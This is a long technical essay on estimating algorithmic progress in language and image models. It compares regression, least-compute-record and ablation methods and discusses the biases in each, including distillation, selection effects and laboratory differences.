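The figure of 3× a year attracted attention because it resembles estimates for training. Genewein and colleagues say it mirrors the 3- to 6-fold yearly gains that other researchers have measured in training. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, compares three such rates. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to train a language model to a fixed performance halves about every 8 months. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that the gain was about 4× a year, a halving time of 6 months. *The Price of Progress* implies about 7½ months. Byrnes thinks the agreement is a coincidence. He says he is no expert and wrote the post quickly, but his argument is about what each number measures, which readers can check without special knowledge.

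He attributes most of the 8-month figure to the way that study treats innovations whose benefit grows with scale. He finds Amodei's guess implausibly high, since 4× a year for seven years would be a 16,000-fold gain, and he suspects that some of it counts the same improvement twice. For example, a company might buy more chips, see its utilisation drop from 60% to 40% because they are harder to coordinate, and have its engineers bring it back to 60%. The engineers have made the system 1.5 times more efficient. A forecaster who credits this gain to algorithms and also multiplies by the full growth in chips, assuming constant utilisation, has counted it twice.

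Several readers replied that Amodei had given 4× as the current rate, not as an average over seven years. Their reading is better, because in the passage Byrnes quotes, Amodei starts from 1.68× a year (Hernandez and Brown's 16-month halving time) and says the pace has probably risen a lot since. Byrnes changed his wording but still reads the passage as implying at least a 3,000-fold gain.

Byrnes accepts the 3× figure for inference and attributes it mainly to distillation, the training of small models on the outputs of larger ones. One reader objected that distillation should give only a one-time gain, because once every small model is distilled, small models improve only as fast as the large ones they learn from. Byrnes answered that improvement in the large models is enough to keep prices falling. If a developer can distil an older frontier model into a 100-billion-parameter model, and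 a newer, better one into a 40-billion-parameter model with the same score, the cost of that score drops by more than half even though the distillation method hasn't changed.

His answer explains how a steady decline is possible, but neither side offered a measurement of how much of the 3× comes from distillation. If he is right, part of the decline in inference cost comes from larger training runs, because a teacher model may be better only because its developer used more compute to train it. Multiplying the 3× by the growth in training compute would then count that compute twice.

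The compute needed to run a model at a fixed score can fall even when the compute needed to train it does not. Between Chinchilla and Llama 3 8B, which the section on parameters compares, inference compute per token fell 2.8-fold a year, close to the 3× a year in The Price of Progress, while training compute rose slightly.

Another difference is that Ho and colleagues' estimate uses a model's error in predicting text, while the price studies use benchmark scores. The reader who objected to the distillation argument also wanted to count training on human feedback and reinforcement learning as efficiency gains, because they let a small model match a much larger one on benchmarks. Neither technique aims to improve text prediction, so an estimate based on prediction error would miss most of their effect. The price studies include that effect, along with any gain from training data that resemble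 the test.

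## Statistical estimates from published models

The 8-month halving time that Byrnes compares with the fall in prices comes from a regression, which requires neither retraining nor price lists. Researchers record the score, training compute and publication date of each published model in a sample. They assume a scaling law, add a term for yearly gains in training efficiency, and find the coefficients that best fit the data. The fitted equation gives the compute needed for any score at any date, including combinations nobody has tried.

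### The effect of a year divided by the effect of compute

In a simple version,

ln L = a − k·ln C − g·t,

where L is the loss, C is training compute and t is the date in years. The coefficient k measures how much the loss falls as compute grows, and g measures how much it falls in a year if compute stays the same. For a fixed loss, k·ln C + g·t has to stay constant, so ln C must fall by g/k a year. The compute requirement therefore falls by a factor of e^(g/k) each year and halves every (k/g)·ln 2 years. If k and g are both 0.05, the loss falls by about 5% a year at constant compute. The requirement then falls 2.7-fold a year and halves every 8.3 months.

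The rate is a ratio, so an error in k matters as much as an error in g. Halving k to 0.025 would raise the yearly fall from 2.7-fold to 7.4-fold.

The regression can separate k from g only if some models used an unusual amount of compute for their date. If every developer's compute grew exactly fourfold a year, ln C would rise by 1.4 a year, and the regression could estimate only the total yearly fall in ln L, which is 1.4k + g. A total of 0.12 is consistent with k = 0.05 and g = 0.05, which imply a 2.7-fold yearly fall in the compute requirement. It is equally consistent with k = 0.08 and g = 0.008, which imply a 1.1-fold fall.

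An advantage of this method is that it does not require choosing a threshold. *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024) describes the result as an average over many thresholds, but warns that the method needs a lot of data and assumes a form of scaling law that is unlikely to be exactly right. It also distinguishes the extra compute that old methods need to match new ones from the compute that new methods save when they match old ones. The two factors are equal in the equation above because its scaling lines are parallel.

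### ImageNet models from 2012 to 2022

Erdil and Besiroglu applied this approach to 124 image classifiers. They took at most three models from each paper and left out later re-implementations, which might benefit from newer software. They also left out models found by automated search, including EfficientNet, the last model in Hernandez and Brown's series. Most papers didn't report training compute, so Erdil and Besiroglu estimated it from the network's design and the number of epochs, or from chip time. When they used chip time, they often assumed 30% utilisation.

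The compute term of their equation has two coefficients, 0.159 for each year and 0.154 for the logarithm of compute. The ratio of the two, about 1.03, implies that the compute requirement falls 2.8-fold a year and halves every 8.1 months. The published figure of 8.95 months is the mean over many fits to resampled data. Its 95% interval runs from 3.55 to 25.4 months, or annual factors from about 10 down to 1.4, so Hernandez and Brown's estimate of 16 months is well within it.

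Erdil and Besiroglu give two reasons why their estimate of progress should be faster. The first is AlexNet's low accuracy, the threshold problem discussed earlier. The second is that their method captures improvements in the software libraries that run on the chips. But faster libraries don't change the number of operations, so they could affect the result only where researchers estimated compute from chip time. If a program reaches 45% utilisation and the researcher assumes 30%, the estimated operation count is a third below the true one.

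They used Shapley values to divide the credit for higher accuracy between methods, compute and data, because the effect of each factor depends on what has already changed. Suppose an old method reaches 60% accuracy, and more compute alone would raise it to 75%, a new method alone to 70%, and both together to 80%. Adding compute first credits it with 15 points and the method with 5, while adding the method first credits each with 10. The Shapley value is the average over both orders, which is 12.5 points for compute and 7.5 for the method.

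Better methods account for 71% of the predicted improvement from AlexNet to ResNeXt-101, but only 25% of the improvement from ResNeXt-101 to BiT-L, a later model trained on far more images. Overall, *Revisiting algorithmic progress* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) attributes roughly 45% of the improvement to compute, 45% to methods and 10% to data. Over three-quarters of the contribution from methods came from better use of compute, and the rest from better use of images.

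These divisions are fragile because several quite different sets of coefficients fit the data almost equally well. Erdil and Besiroglu therefore added a statistical penalty that pulls the coefficients towards zero. Without it, about 5% of the resampled datasets gave unrealistic values for the effect of data. According to a reply from the researchers' side in an online discussion of *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, models with unusual amounts of compute or data for their date would help substantially. Training such models now would not fully solve the problem, because techniques designed for large models often do worse than older ones in small runs.

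### Language models from 2012 to 2023

Erdil and Besiroglu, with Anson Ho and six others, extended the approach to text in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected over 400 models from about 200 papers, tested 25 models themselves, and had all the necessary figures for 231 of them. The scores are losses on Wikipedia articles and on the Penn Treebank, an older text collection that researchers had used for many years. Limiting the main fit to three models per paper removed about 50 more.

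The team started from the same form of scaling law as Xiao and colleagues, with one constant added,

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where E is the loss that no model can remove. It then replaced N and D, the parameters and training tokens, with effective quantities that grow with the date Y:

N_eff = N·e^(n(Y − Y₀)) and D_eff = D·e^(d(Y − Y₀)).

A model from a later year behaves like an older model with more parameters, trained on more text. Since training compute is about 6ND, the growth rates of effective parameters and effective data add up to the growth rate of effective compute. If effective parameters doubled every 24 months and effective data every 12, effective compute would double every 8 months, because 1/24 + 1/12 = 1/8.

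The team tried around 90 versions of the equation and compared them by leaving out one model at a time and predicting its loss. The preferred version has separate constants A and B for each benchmark but the same exponents for all of them. It sets E to zero because the data were too noisy to estimate it. The central estimate has stayed near 8 months through several revisions, but its interval has widened.

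| Version of the estimate | Halving time | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| First version, preferred equation | 8.4 months | 4.5 to 14.3 (95%) |
| First version, ten best equations | 7.8 months | 1.5 to 17.6 (95%) |
| Conference version, preferred equation | 6.1 months | 3.3 to 11.3 (90%) |
| Conference version, across equations | 7.5 months | 1.7 to 22.5 |
| Later figure from Epoch AI | about 7.6 months (3× a year) | about 2 to 20 (95%) |

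The abstract of the conference version of *Algorithmic progress in language models* gives a halving time of about 8 months across equations, with a 90% interval of about 2 to 22 months. The last row comes from Epoch AI, which gives an interval of 1.5- to 64-fold a year after updating the data. Epoch AI also reports that Parker Whitfill, an economist who has studied these estimates, found a bug in the code, and that correcting it changed the numbers little. The team is sceptical of the fast end of the interval, which would multiply efficiency by more than 200,000 in three years.

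The team's most quoted result is an extrapolation that better methods improved performance between 2014 and 2023 by the same amount as a 22,000-fold increase in compute would have. Physical training compute grew about a million-fold in the same years, so effective compute, the product of the two, grew about 22 billion-fold. The 22,000-fold figure is extremely sensitive to the halving time, because nine years contain many halvings. A halving time of 7.5 months gives about 22,000-fold, but the preferred estimate of 8.4 months gives only about 7,400-fold. The ends of the interval for that estimate give about 190-fold and 17 million-fold.

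Nobody has observed a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency. The team points out that no two models in its data differ by even 10,000 times, which is unsurprising because early researchers had no reason to use huge amounts of compute on old methods. The team also says the result is not compelling evidence that a very small modern model could match a much larger one.

To estimate the Transformer's effect from the same data, the team added a factor for it to the equation and found that Transformers lowered the loss by 4.6% compared with other designs. Because loss falls slowly as compute grows, getting the same reduction from compute alone would take 7.2 times more of it (95% interval 3.3 to 46), which equals nearly two years of average algorithmic progress. But when the team repeated the main analysis without the Transformers, the interval for the halving time ran from −30.6 to 34.8 months, so the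 remaining data cannot show that methods improved.

Scaling has a larger Shapley share of the gains in language models than in image models. *Algorithmic progress in language models* attributes 60 to 95% of the gains to more compute and data, and 5 to 40% to better methods. Methods contributed about 41% of the gains between a 2012 recurrent network and a 2016 LSTM, but only about 7% between a 2018 Transformer and GPT-3. Developers were enlarging their models much faster by then, which reduces the share of methods even if methods improve at a constant rate. When the team allowed the halving time to change at the start of a chosen year, it found no clear slowdown after 2018, though it had too little data to detect a modest one.

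### One capability scale for many benchmarks

Most benchmarks are useful for only a year or two before the best models score near 100%, so a long series needs some way to connect them. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They assumed that

score = σ(s × (capability − difficulty)),

where σ is the S-shaped function from the image study, each model has one capability, and each benchmark has one difficulty and one slope s. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared if other models took both tests. On this scale GPT-4 is at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65, and the best models improved by 0.55 units a year.

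The scale uses no information about dates or compute. Ho and colleagues brought these in afterwards with the equation

capability = k·ln C + b,

where b is the quality of a model's methods and data. To estimate k, they compared models of different sizes within one family, whose developer had used the same methods and data for all of them. Three families had enough models: LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1, all from Meta. The average k was 0.168. With k fixed, they calculated b for every model and found that it rose by 0.297 a year among the best models at each date, leaving out distilled ones. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

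Estimates from the three families differ considerably. LLaMA 2 has a k of 0.20 and gives a rate of 4× a year, while LLaMA 3.1 has a k of 0.12 and gives 20×. A low k raises the rate both by leaving more of the improvement for b to explain and by making each unit of b equivalent to more compute. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 figure but found no strong reason to exclude it. The estimate also depends on how a developer enlarges its models. If all sizes train on the same amount of text, k measures the value of extra parameters alone, which can be higher or lower than the value of compute divided between parameters and text.

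They also tried other ways of getting a rate from the same data.

| Method | Yearly fall in training compute | Range |
|---|---|---|
| k from three families, most capable models | 6× | 1× to 50× |
| k from three families, models with the highest b | 9× | 3× to 40× |
| k from all models, most capable models | 2.7× | 1.1× to 6.5× |
| k from all models, models with the highest b | 3.5× | 2.6× to 4.8× |
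| Regression on compute and date together | 20× | 7× to 40× |
| Direct observation | 10× (median) | 2× to 400× |

Ho and colleagues explain why estimating k from all models gives low rates. Newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods, so fitting a line through all of them attributes to compute some of the improvement that came from methods. The regression includes the date to prevent this, but compute rose over time, so its effect is hard to separate from that of the date. The all-model estimate's narrower interval doesn't make it more reliable, because the interval doesn't allow for this bias.

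The direct check grouped models into narrow bands of capability and, within each band, kept the first model and every later one that used less compute than any before it. Ten bands had enough models for an estimate, and six of them gave between 3× and 40× a year. The two most extreme results, 300× and 400×, come from overlapping bands and so probably reflect many of the same models. Short gaps between releases can also distort this kind of comparison. GPT-5 appeared about a month after Grok 4, with similar performance and about a fifth of the training compute. As a yearly rate, that would be a factor of 5^12, or about 240 million.

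### Better methods and larger training runs

All these regressions on compute and date assume that the quality of methods depends only on the date. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, objects that laboratories differ in the quality of their methods at any given time, and that each chooses its training compute knowing how good its own methods are. If the laboratories with the best methods also train the largest models, a regression attributes some of the effect of better methods to compute. The estimate of k is then too high, and the estimated rate of algorithmic progress is too low.

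An invented example shows the size of the effect. Every tenfold increase in effective compute adds 10 points to a score, and a large laboratory always uses ten times as much compute as a small one. Over one year, each laboratory's compute and the efficiency of its methods both grow by a factor of 3.2. The columns differ only in how efficient the large laboratory's methods are compared with the small one's.

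| | Equal methods | Large laboratory's methods twice as efficient | Large laboratory's methods half as efficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small laboratory, first year | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Large laboratory, first year | 10 | 13 | 7 |
| Small laboratory, second year | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Large laboratory, second year | 20 | 23 | 17 |
| Fitted points per tenfold compute | 10 | 13 | 7 |
| Fitted points per year at constant compute | 5 | 3.5 | 6.5 |
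| Inferred yearly gain in efficiency | 3.2× | 1.9× | 8.5× |

In the middle case, the regression associates a tenfold increase in compute with 13 more points. The small laboratory increased its compute by half an order of magnitude, so the regression attributes 6.5 points of its 10-point improvement to compute and the other 3.5 to the year. The inferred gain is 10^(3.5/13), or about 1.9-fold, although the true gain is 3.2-fold in every column. The equation fits all four scores perfectly in every column, so the bias cannot be detected from the quality of the fit.

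The direction of the bias is uncertain. Whitfill suggests that companies with the largest datasets may also have the most skilled engineers, which would make published rates too low. But a company with better methods might lead the market with a smaller training run, which would make published rates too high. He simulated both possibilities with the dates and dataset sizes from the 2024 language-model study. With a true rate of 45% a year, a correlation of 0.5 between dataset size and the quality of methods gave an estimate of 16.5%, and a correlation of −0.5 gave 93%. He cautions that these figures depend on how much laboratories differ, which he had to assume.

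Whitfill also makes a first guess at the size of the error. Controlled experiments with fixed methods give an exponent β for training data of about 0.37, while the 2024 study's fit gives about 0.04. If the fitted exponent is nine times too small, dividing by it makes progress look nine times too fast, and the true halving time would be about six years instead of eight months. Whitfill says the two exponents could differ for many other reasons.

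Much of the gap probably arises because the 0.37 applies only to the part of the loss that more data can remove, whereas the 2024 study set the irreducible loss E to zero, so its exponent applies to the whole loss. If the removable part is an eighth of the total, an exponent of 0.37 on that part is equivalent to one of about 0.046 on the total. The coefficient for time shrinks in the same proportion, so the ratio between them is unchanged. This agrees with the team's report that including E made little difference to the halving time. The ninefold correction is therefore likely to be far too large, but the objection doesn't depend on that correction.

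In a reply in Epoch AI's newsletter, Ho conceded that the assumption of equal methods across laboratories is clearly false and called the objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". He still thinks severalfold progress per year is likely, partly because different approaches point to it. He also cites a single comparison in which OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b scored much higher on MMLU than GPT-3 with the same training compute, which implies a 2- to 5-fold gain per year. Most of the approaches use published models and could share the bias, so their agreement is weaker support than it seems.

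The family method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* partly avoids the problem. Methods don't vary within a family, so they can't distort its k, and differences between laboratories appear in b instead. The paper's results also allow a rough test of the direction of the bias. Its regression on compute and date gives 0.37 capability units a year and a 20-fold yearly gain, which together imply a k of about 0.12. The families give a higher k, 0.168. This difference would arise if laboratories with better methods had used less compute than their rivals, in which case the 20-fold rate is too high. But LLaMA 3.1 alone also has a k of 0.12, so the difference may be noise.

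### What else the time coefficient includes

Anything that improved over the years and isn't in the equation raises the coefficient for time. The most important example is the quality of training data. *Algorithmic progress in language models* acknowledges that when a model needed less text, the equation can't show whether the text was better or the method learned more from it. Splitting the gain into parameter efficiency and data efficiency doesn't resolve this, because cleaner text and a better learning method could both count as data efficiency. Ho adds that the split is unstable. The fit usually assigned most of the gain to data efficiency, but small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes assigned most of it to parameter efficiency.

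Distillation has a similar effect, because a dataset normally records only the compute used to train the smaller model. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the capability of its teacher, BERT, with about 3% of the training compute. In a regression, DistilBERT would look like a thirtyfold improvement in methods, although nobody could have made it without training BERT first. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* leaves distilled models out of its main estimate, but companies often don't disclose whether they distilled a model or how much of its training text came from other models.

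The growth of compute can also raise the time coefficient. If a method helps more in larger runs, its benefit grows as developers scale up, and in an equation with fixed exponents this will appear as yearly progress even if nobody invents anything new. The 2024 team tested equations in which the exponents changed over time. These equations predicted the models left out of the fitting almost as well as the team's preferred equation did, so the data cannot rule out this effect.

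Some of the measured progress may come from developers getting better at the tests in particular. For text prediction, researchers may have gradually adopted more favourable ways of measuring the loss, though the 2024 team considers the improvements too large to come from this alone. To check for training aimed at benchmarks, Ho and colleagues estimated capability separately from recent benchmarks that leading companies report and from ones they don't. Estimates from the reported benchmarks were 0.12 units higher, about a fifth of a year's progress at the frontier, but the difference was not statistically significant. This comparison would not detect training on a general type of task, such as competition mathematics, that raises scores on both groups of benchmarks without improving much else.

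## The least compute that reaches each capability level

Ho and colleagues supplemented their regression, which depends on an assumed equation, with a direct check that does not. They fit a line through the models that each reached a given capability level with less training compute than any earlier model.

Aaron Scher's main method in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) was to find the least compute that reaches each capability level. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on AI governance, quotes a range of 3× to 60× a year for algorithmic progress, and Scher's result is the upper end of that range.

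### A line for each score

Scher took training compute from Epoch AI's database and scores from Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which at the time averaged ten benchmarks. He used only models with compute estimates that the database rates as "confident" or "likely", and fitted a separate line at every fifth point of the index.

| Index score | Models that reached it | Records | Period of the records | Yearly fall in training compute |
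|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 80 | 7 | Mar 2023 – Aug 2025 | 16× |
| 10 | 67 | 3 | Mar 2023 – Apr 2024 | 70× |
| 15 | 57 | 6 | Mar 2023 – Jul 2025 | 11× |
| 20 | 51 | 8 | Mar 2023 – Jul 2025 | 8.6× |
| 25 | 39 | 7 | Jul 2024 – Jul 2025 | 210× |
| 30 | 31 | 5 | Dec 2024 – Sep 2025 | 17× |
| 35 | 30 | 5 | Jan 2025 – Sep 2025 | 26× |
| 40 | 22 | 6 | Jan 2025 – Sep 2025 | 17× |
| 45 | 15 | 6 | Feb 2025 – Sep 2025 | 30,000× |

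Scores of 50 and above had at most two records each, so Scher gave them no weight in his average. He weighted the other nine scores by judgement and averaged their slopes on a logarithmic scale, which gave 57× a year, or about 60×. The median slope is 16× a year. At these rates, the compute needed to reach a given score halves every 2 months and every 2.9 months, respectively.

The line for a score of 45, which is based on six models released within seven months, accounts for much of the gap between the two figures. Without it, the weighted mean drops from 57× to about 25× a year. Scher, who also takes earlier studies into account, judges the overall rate to be about 20× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×. Ho, writing for Epoch AI, guesses about 10×, with an interval of 2× to 50×.

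### How two models can set the rate

The series for 45 starts with xAI's Grok 3. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which also passed 45 and probably used much less compute. Scher acknowledges that nobody made that much algorithmic progress in a week.

The rate depends strongly on release dates, as Grok 4 and GPT-5 from the previous section show. The fivefold compute saving between them came within a month, which works out to a yearly factor of about 240 million. The factor would have been 5^6, or about 16,000, if OpenAI had released GPT-5 one month later, and 5 if the gap had been a full year. Scher left Grok 4 out of his main analysis because its compute estimate is less certain. When he included it, the lines for scores of 50 to 65, with three records each, gave yearly factors between 145 million and 26 quadrillion.

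The fivefold difference probably reflects choices the two companies had made long before that month. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes Grok 3 and Grok 4 as probably inefficient for their size. OpenAI had put its effort into post-training, the stage that follows the initial training on text. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) traces the saving to new reasoning techniques, which date from about September 2024.

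Rohin Shah, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, at first argued that Scher's results depended heavily on two inefficient, high-compute models, Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Scher removed both and got a weighted mean of 44× and the same median. Shah withdrew the claim but still thinks the estimates are too high and that 3× is too low. Scher expected the least compute needed to reach the score of DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, an efficient model from September 2025, to fall 20-fold within a year, and Shah expected it to fall about 13-fold.

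Shah also suggested giving two rates, one for catching up with Grok or Llama and one for catching up with GPT, Claude or Gemini. This seems sensible, since an average of the two describes neither case.

### Why compute can dominate at the top and matter less below it

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, separated the contributions of compute, shared methods and individual companies. They collected 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, left out reasoning models, and used scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, corrected for guessing. Their equation is

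logit(score) = β₀ + β₁·log₁₀(C) + period effect + developer effect + residual.

The period effect captures progress that all developers share. The developer effect captures one developer's lasting advantage in methods or data, so including it partly addresses Whitfill's objection that developers are not equally good. The residual is whatever is specific to one model.

Ten times more compute adds 0.79 to the logit. For the same compute and developer, models from the last of the three periods have a logit 0.69 higher than models from the first. Shared progress therefore had the same effect as multiplying compute by 10^(0.69/0.79), or about 7.5. Measured between the midpoints of the first and last periods, that is about 3.5× a year.

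The coefficients give reasons for caution about this rate. The middle period has an effect of 0.70, so the regression shows no shared progress between it and the last period. Among the 122 models from major developers, the shared gain is only about 2.2-fold and is not statistically significant.

Mertens and colleagues then compared the best model of the first period with the best of the last. They also compared the models from those two periods that reached a modest score of 15% with the least compute. The table shows how much each component changed the logit.

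| | Best model | Least compute for 15% |
|---|---|---|
| Models compared | Llama 2 70B, GPT-4.5 | Flan-UL2, Minitron 4B |
| Score | 30% → 85% | 17% → 18% |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 10^23.9 → 10^27.6 | 10^23.1 → 10^21.4 |
| Change from compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Change from shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Change from developer | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Change from individual model | −1.3 | 0.0 |

Shared progress adds 0.7 in both columns. At the top, developers used better methods and also increased compute about 5,000-fold, so compute accounts for most of the improvement. Mertens and colleagues attribute 77% of the earlier model's performance to compute and 88% of the later one's, which they summarise as 80 to 90%. At a fixed score, performance doesn't change, so better methods show up as lower compute. The compute required fell 50-fold among major developers, and about 8,000-fold when small developers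 are included.

Both results can therefore be true, but the 80 to 90% figure is less certain than it looks. Compute grew 5,000-fold between Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5, in about 19 months. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that the compute used in the largest training runs grows about 5× a year, or 13-fold over the same period. The difference is partly because the comparison starts with Llama 2 70B, even though the stronger GPT-4 was already available. GPT-4.5's compute is also an outside estimate, since OpenAI hasn't published it.

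When Mertens and colleagues leave out such estimates, the series ends with DeepSeek-V3, at 10^25.8 FLOP. This figure comes from the formula 6ND, using the model's total parameters. Counting only the active parameters gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, 18 times less. With the same coefficient, compute's contribution to the 1.8-logit difference between the two models' scores then falls from 1.5 to about 0.5 logits. Compute was surely important at the frontier, but the evidence that its share was as high as 80 to 90% is weak.

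### Following and leading

Scher measured catch-up progress, which researchers can observe because later models reach the same capability with less compute. Frontier progress is harder to observe because nobody has a commercial reason to train an old method with today's largest compute budget.

Catching up is probably easier than leading. A follower knows that the result is possible and can often read or guess how the leader achieved it. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1 with 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and guesses that OpenAI had used ten times as much for o1 a few months earlier. Followers can also train on the output of the leader's model.

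None of these advantages helps a company that is already ahead, which has to find new methods or spend more on compute. Catch-up can therefore be fast while frontier progress is much slower, and which rate to use depends on the question. *The Closing Window* is about how long governments can control dangerous models by monitoring large computing clusters, which depends on the catch-up rate. The compute needed to reach a given capability takes over six years to fall a thousandfold if it falls 3× a year, but only about 20 months if it falls 60× a year.

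### The teacher's compute

Distillation makes the two rates diverge because the usual count leaves out the compute used to train the teacher model. DistilBERT, the example from the previous section, has 40% fewer parameters than BERT and took 3% as much compute to train. If training BERT took 100 units of compute, a developer who already has BERT can get nearly the same capability with 3 more units, a 33-fold reduction. A developer who has neither model must train both, which takes 103 units, so distillation would not have helped anyone reach BERT's capability first.

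The distillation step can be tiny compared with the teacher's training. Epoch AI reports that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1. Writing them with R1 and training a 32-billion-parameter model on them takes roughly 10^21 FLOP by the approximations used earlier, while R1's own training took nearly 4,000 times as much. (The smaller model also needs its own initial training.)

The compute a distilled model appears to save also depends on the test. Epoch AI compares R1 with several smaller models distilled from it, all based on Alibaba's Qwen2.5.

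| Model | Active parameters | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 97% | 72% |
| Distilled, 32B | 32 billion | 94% | 62% |
| Distilled, 7B | 7 billion | 93% | 49% |
| Distilled, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 84% | 34% |

The 7-billion-parameter model keeps nearly all of R1's mathematical ability but loses much of its performance on science questions. Epoch AI finds reductions in pre-training compute of several orders of magnitude on MATH and severalfold on GPQA Diamond. It guesses that the reduction is also severalfold across a broad range of abilities.

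Synthetic data, or training text written by another model, raises the same accounting problem, but with no clear division between teacher and student models. A developer may use a large model to write, filter or grade a small part of the training text, and outsiders rarely know how much. The 50-fold fall in Mertens and colleagues' data may include a case of this kind, Nvidia's Minitron. With 4 billion parameters and 10^21.4 FLOP of training compute, it can have trained on only about 100 billion tokens, very few for a recent model. Nvidia probably started from a larger model whose compute is not included in that figure.

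Scher deliberately keeps distilled models in his sample because, he argues, later developers will catch up partly by copying strong models where they are available. This choice is right for forecasting how capabilities spread, as long as developers keep selling access to their best models. But it would be wrong to apply the resulting rate to the frontier.

There is also some evidence that distillation explains less of the measured rate than these examples suggest. When Ho and colleagues added distilled models back to their statistical analysis, the estimate fell from about 6× a year to about 5×. But their main sample may already have included distilled models whose developers hadn't disclosed the distillation.

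### How selection creates a trend

The least compute used so far to reach a capability level can fall without any algorithmic progress, because models vary in efficiency and a later one may happen to need less. Mertens and colleagues' residuals allow a rough estimate of the size of this effect. They find that, among models from the same developer, one at the 90th percentile of efficiency gets 41 times as much from its compute as one at the 10th.

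Suppose that models vary this much, with a bell-shaped distribution on a logarithmic scale, and that methods never improve. The best of ten models would then typically need about 9 times less compute than an average model, and the best of 50 about 26 times less. Scher's series for a score of 20 draws on 51 models over 28 months, so chance alone would make the lowest compute on record fall by about 4× a year, compared with the 8.6× he measured. The actual effect is probably smaller, because the 41-fold spread includes specialised models and Scher's sample may vary less. Still, picking out the best models could account for a substantial part of a rate like this, and it distorts short series most, because records fall fastest over the first few models.

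Errors in the compute estimates have a similar effect. A model whose compute is greatly underestimated can set a record, while one whose compute is greatly overestimated usually drops out of the series unless it is the first model. An early version of Scher's analysis estimated progress at about 200× a year, largely because the database had the wrong compute for a couple of models.

Many developers don't disclose their compute, which can make the estimated rate of progress too high or too low. Scher's series for scores of 5, 10, 15 and 20 all start with GPT-4, which scores 21.5. GPT-3.5 Turbo had already scored 8.3, but it has no compute estimate. The series for 5 therefore starts with a much larger model than that score required, which exaggerates the later fall in compute. But closed models with unknown compute may have reached some scores with less compute than any model in the sample.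 Shah expects missing models to make such estimates of the rate too low in most cases.

Training aimed at benchmarks also lowers the compute needed for a given score. The index that Scher used includes tests of agents that use software tools. Hardly anyone trained models to do this in 2023, which is part of why older models do badly on these tests. Scher replies that people will want to know how much compute it takes to get the abilities they need now. That is a fair reason to use the index, but it is also a reason not to attribute the whole fall in compute to better general methods.

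Results on mathematics hint at the size of this effect. When Mertens and colleagues repeated their analysis on MATH Level 5, a set of hard competition problems, shared progress rose from 7.5-fold to 11-fold, and the spread in efficiency among individual models rose from 41-fold to 186-fold. They suggest that some developers had targeted mathematics.

### GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b

Comparing two models released years apart avoids some of these problems. GPT-3, from 2020, and gpt-oss-20b, from August 2025, used about the same training compute, and Epoch AI used the difference in their MMLU scores to calculate the yearly gain of 2× to 5× mentioned in the previous section. To convert that difference into compute, Epoch AI looked at how MMLU scores rose with pre-training compute among OpenAI's non-reasoning GPT models and worked out how much more compute would have produced the same improvement.

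Over the roughly 5.2 years between the models, the yearly rate compounds to a total gain of 37-fold to 4,300-fold. The range is wide because of the conversion from scores to compute. The release dates matter little, since moving one by a month would change a rate of 5× only to about 4.9×.

The newer model used the same compute differently. GPT-3 uses all of its 175 billion parameters on each token, while OpenAI reports that gpt-oss-20b has 20.9 billion and uses 3.6 billion per token. At equal training compute, gpt-oss-20b must have trained on nearly 50 times as many tokens. Part of the gain therefore comes from a better balance between model size and data, and some probably comes from better training text.

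The estimate is still biased in both directions. The GPT models used for the conversion also improved in their methods, so the curve overstates the effect of compute and makes the estimated rate of algorithmic progress too low. Other factors could make it too high. MMLU appeared a few months after GPT-3, so only later developers could train models for it. The newer model also reasons before it answers, which takes more inference compute, and OpenAI may have trained it partly on the outputs of larger models.

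At 60× a year, the total gain over these 5.2 years would have been almost two billion. This is a good reason not to extend Scher's rate to a longer period, but it doesn't refute his estimate, which covers only the last two and a half of those years and measures the model that used the least compute at each date.

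## Experiments that remove one innovation at a time

GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b differ in architecture, training text and post-training, so comparing them can't show how much each change contributed. Researchers can isolate one change by training models that differ only in that component. In these ablation experiments, they usually take a modern model, swap one component for an older version, and measure how much more training compute the altered model needs to reach the same loss. If it needs 1.4 times as much, the newer component has a compute-equivalent gain of 1.4 at that loss.

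A single ablation measures an innovation's gain at only one scale. To see whether the gain changes with scale, researchers train models with and without the innovation at many sizes, fit a scaling law to each set, and compare the two curves.

### When the slopes differ

The example in the first section used two parallel scaling lines, so the gain was 9.3 at every loss. In this example, the old method follows L = 10·C^(−0.1) and the new one follows L = 10·C^(−0.12).

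| Loss to reach | Old method's compute | New method's compute | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,024 | 323 | 3.2 |
| 2.5 | 1.05 million | 104,000 | 10 |
| 1.25 | 1.07 billion | 33.6 million | 32 |

Since both methods reach the same loss when C_new = C_old^(5/6), the gain as a function of the old method's compute is

f(C) = C / C^(5/6) = C^(1/6).

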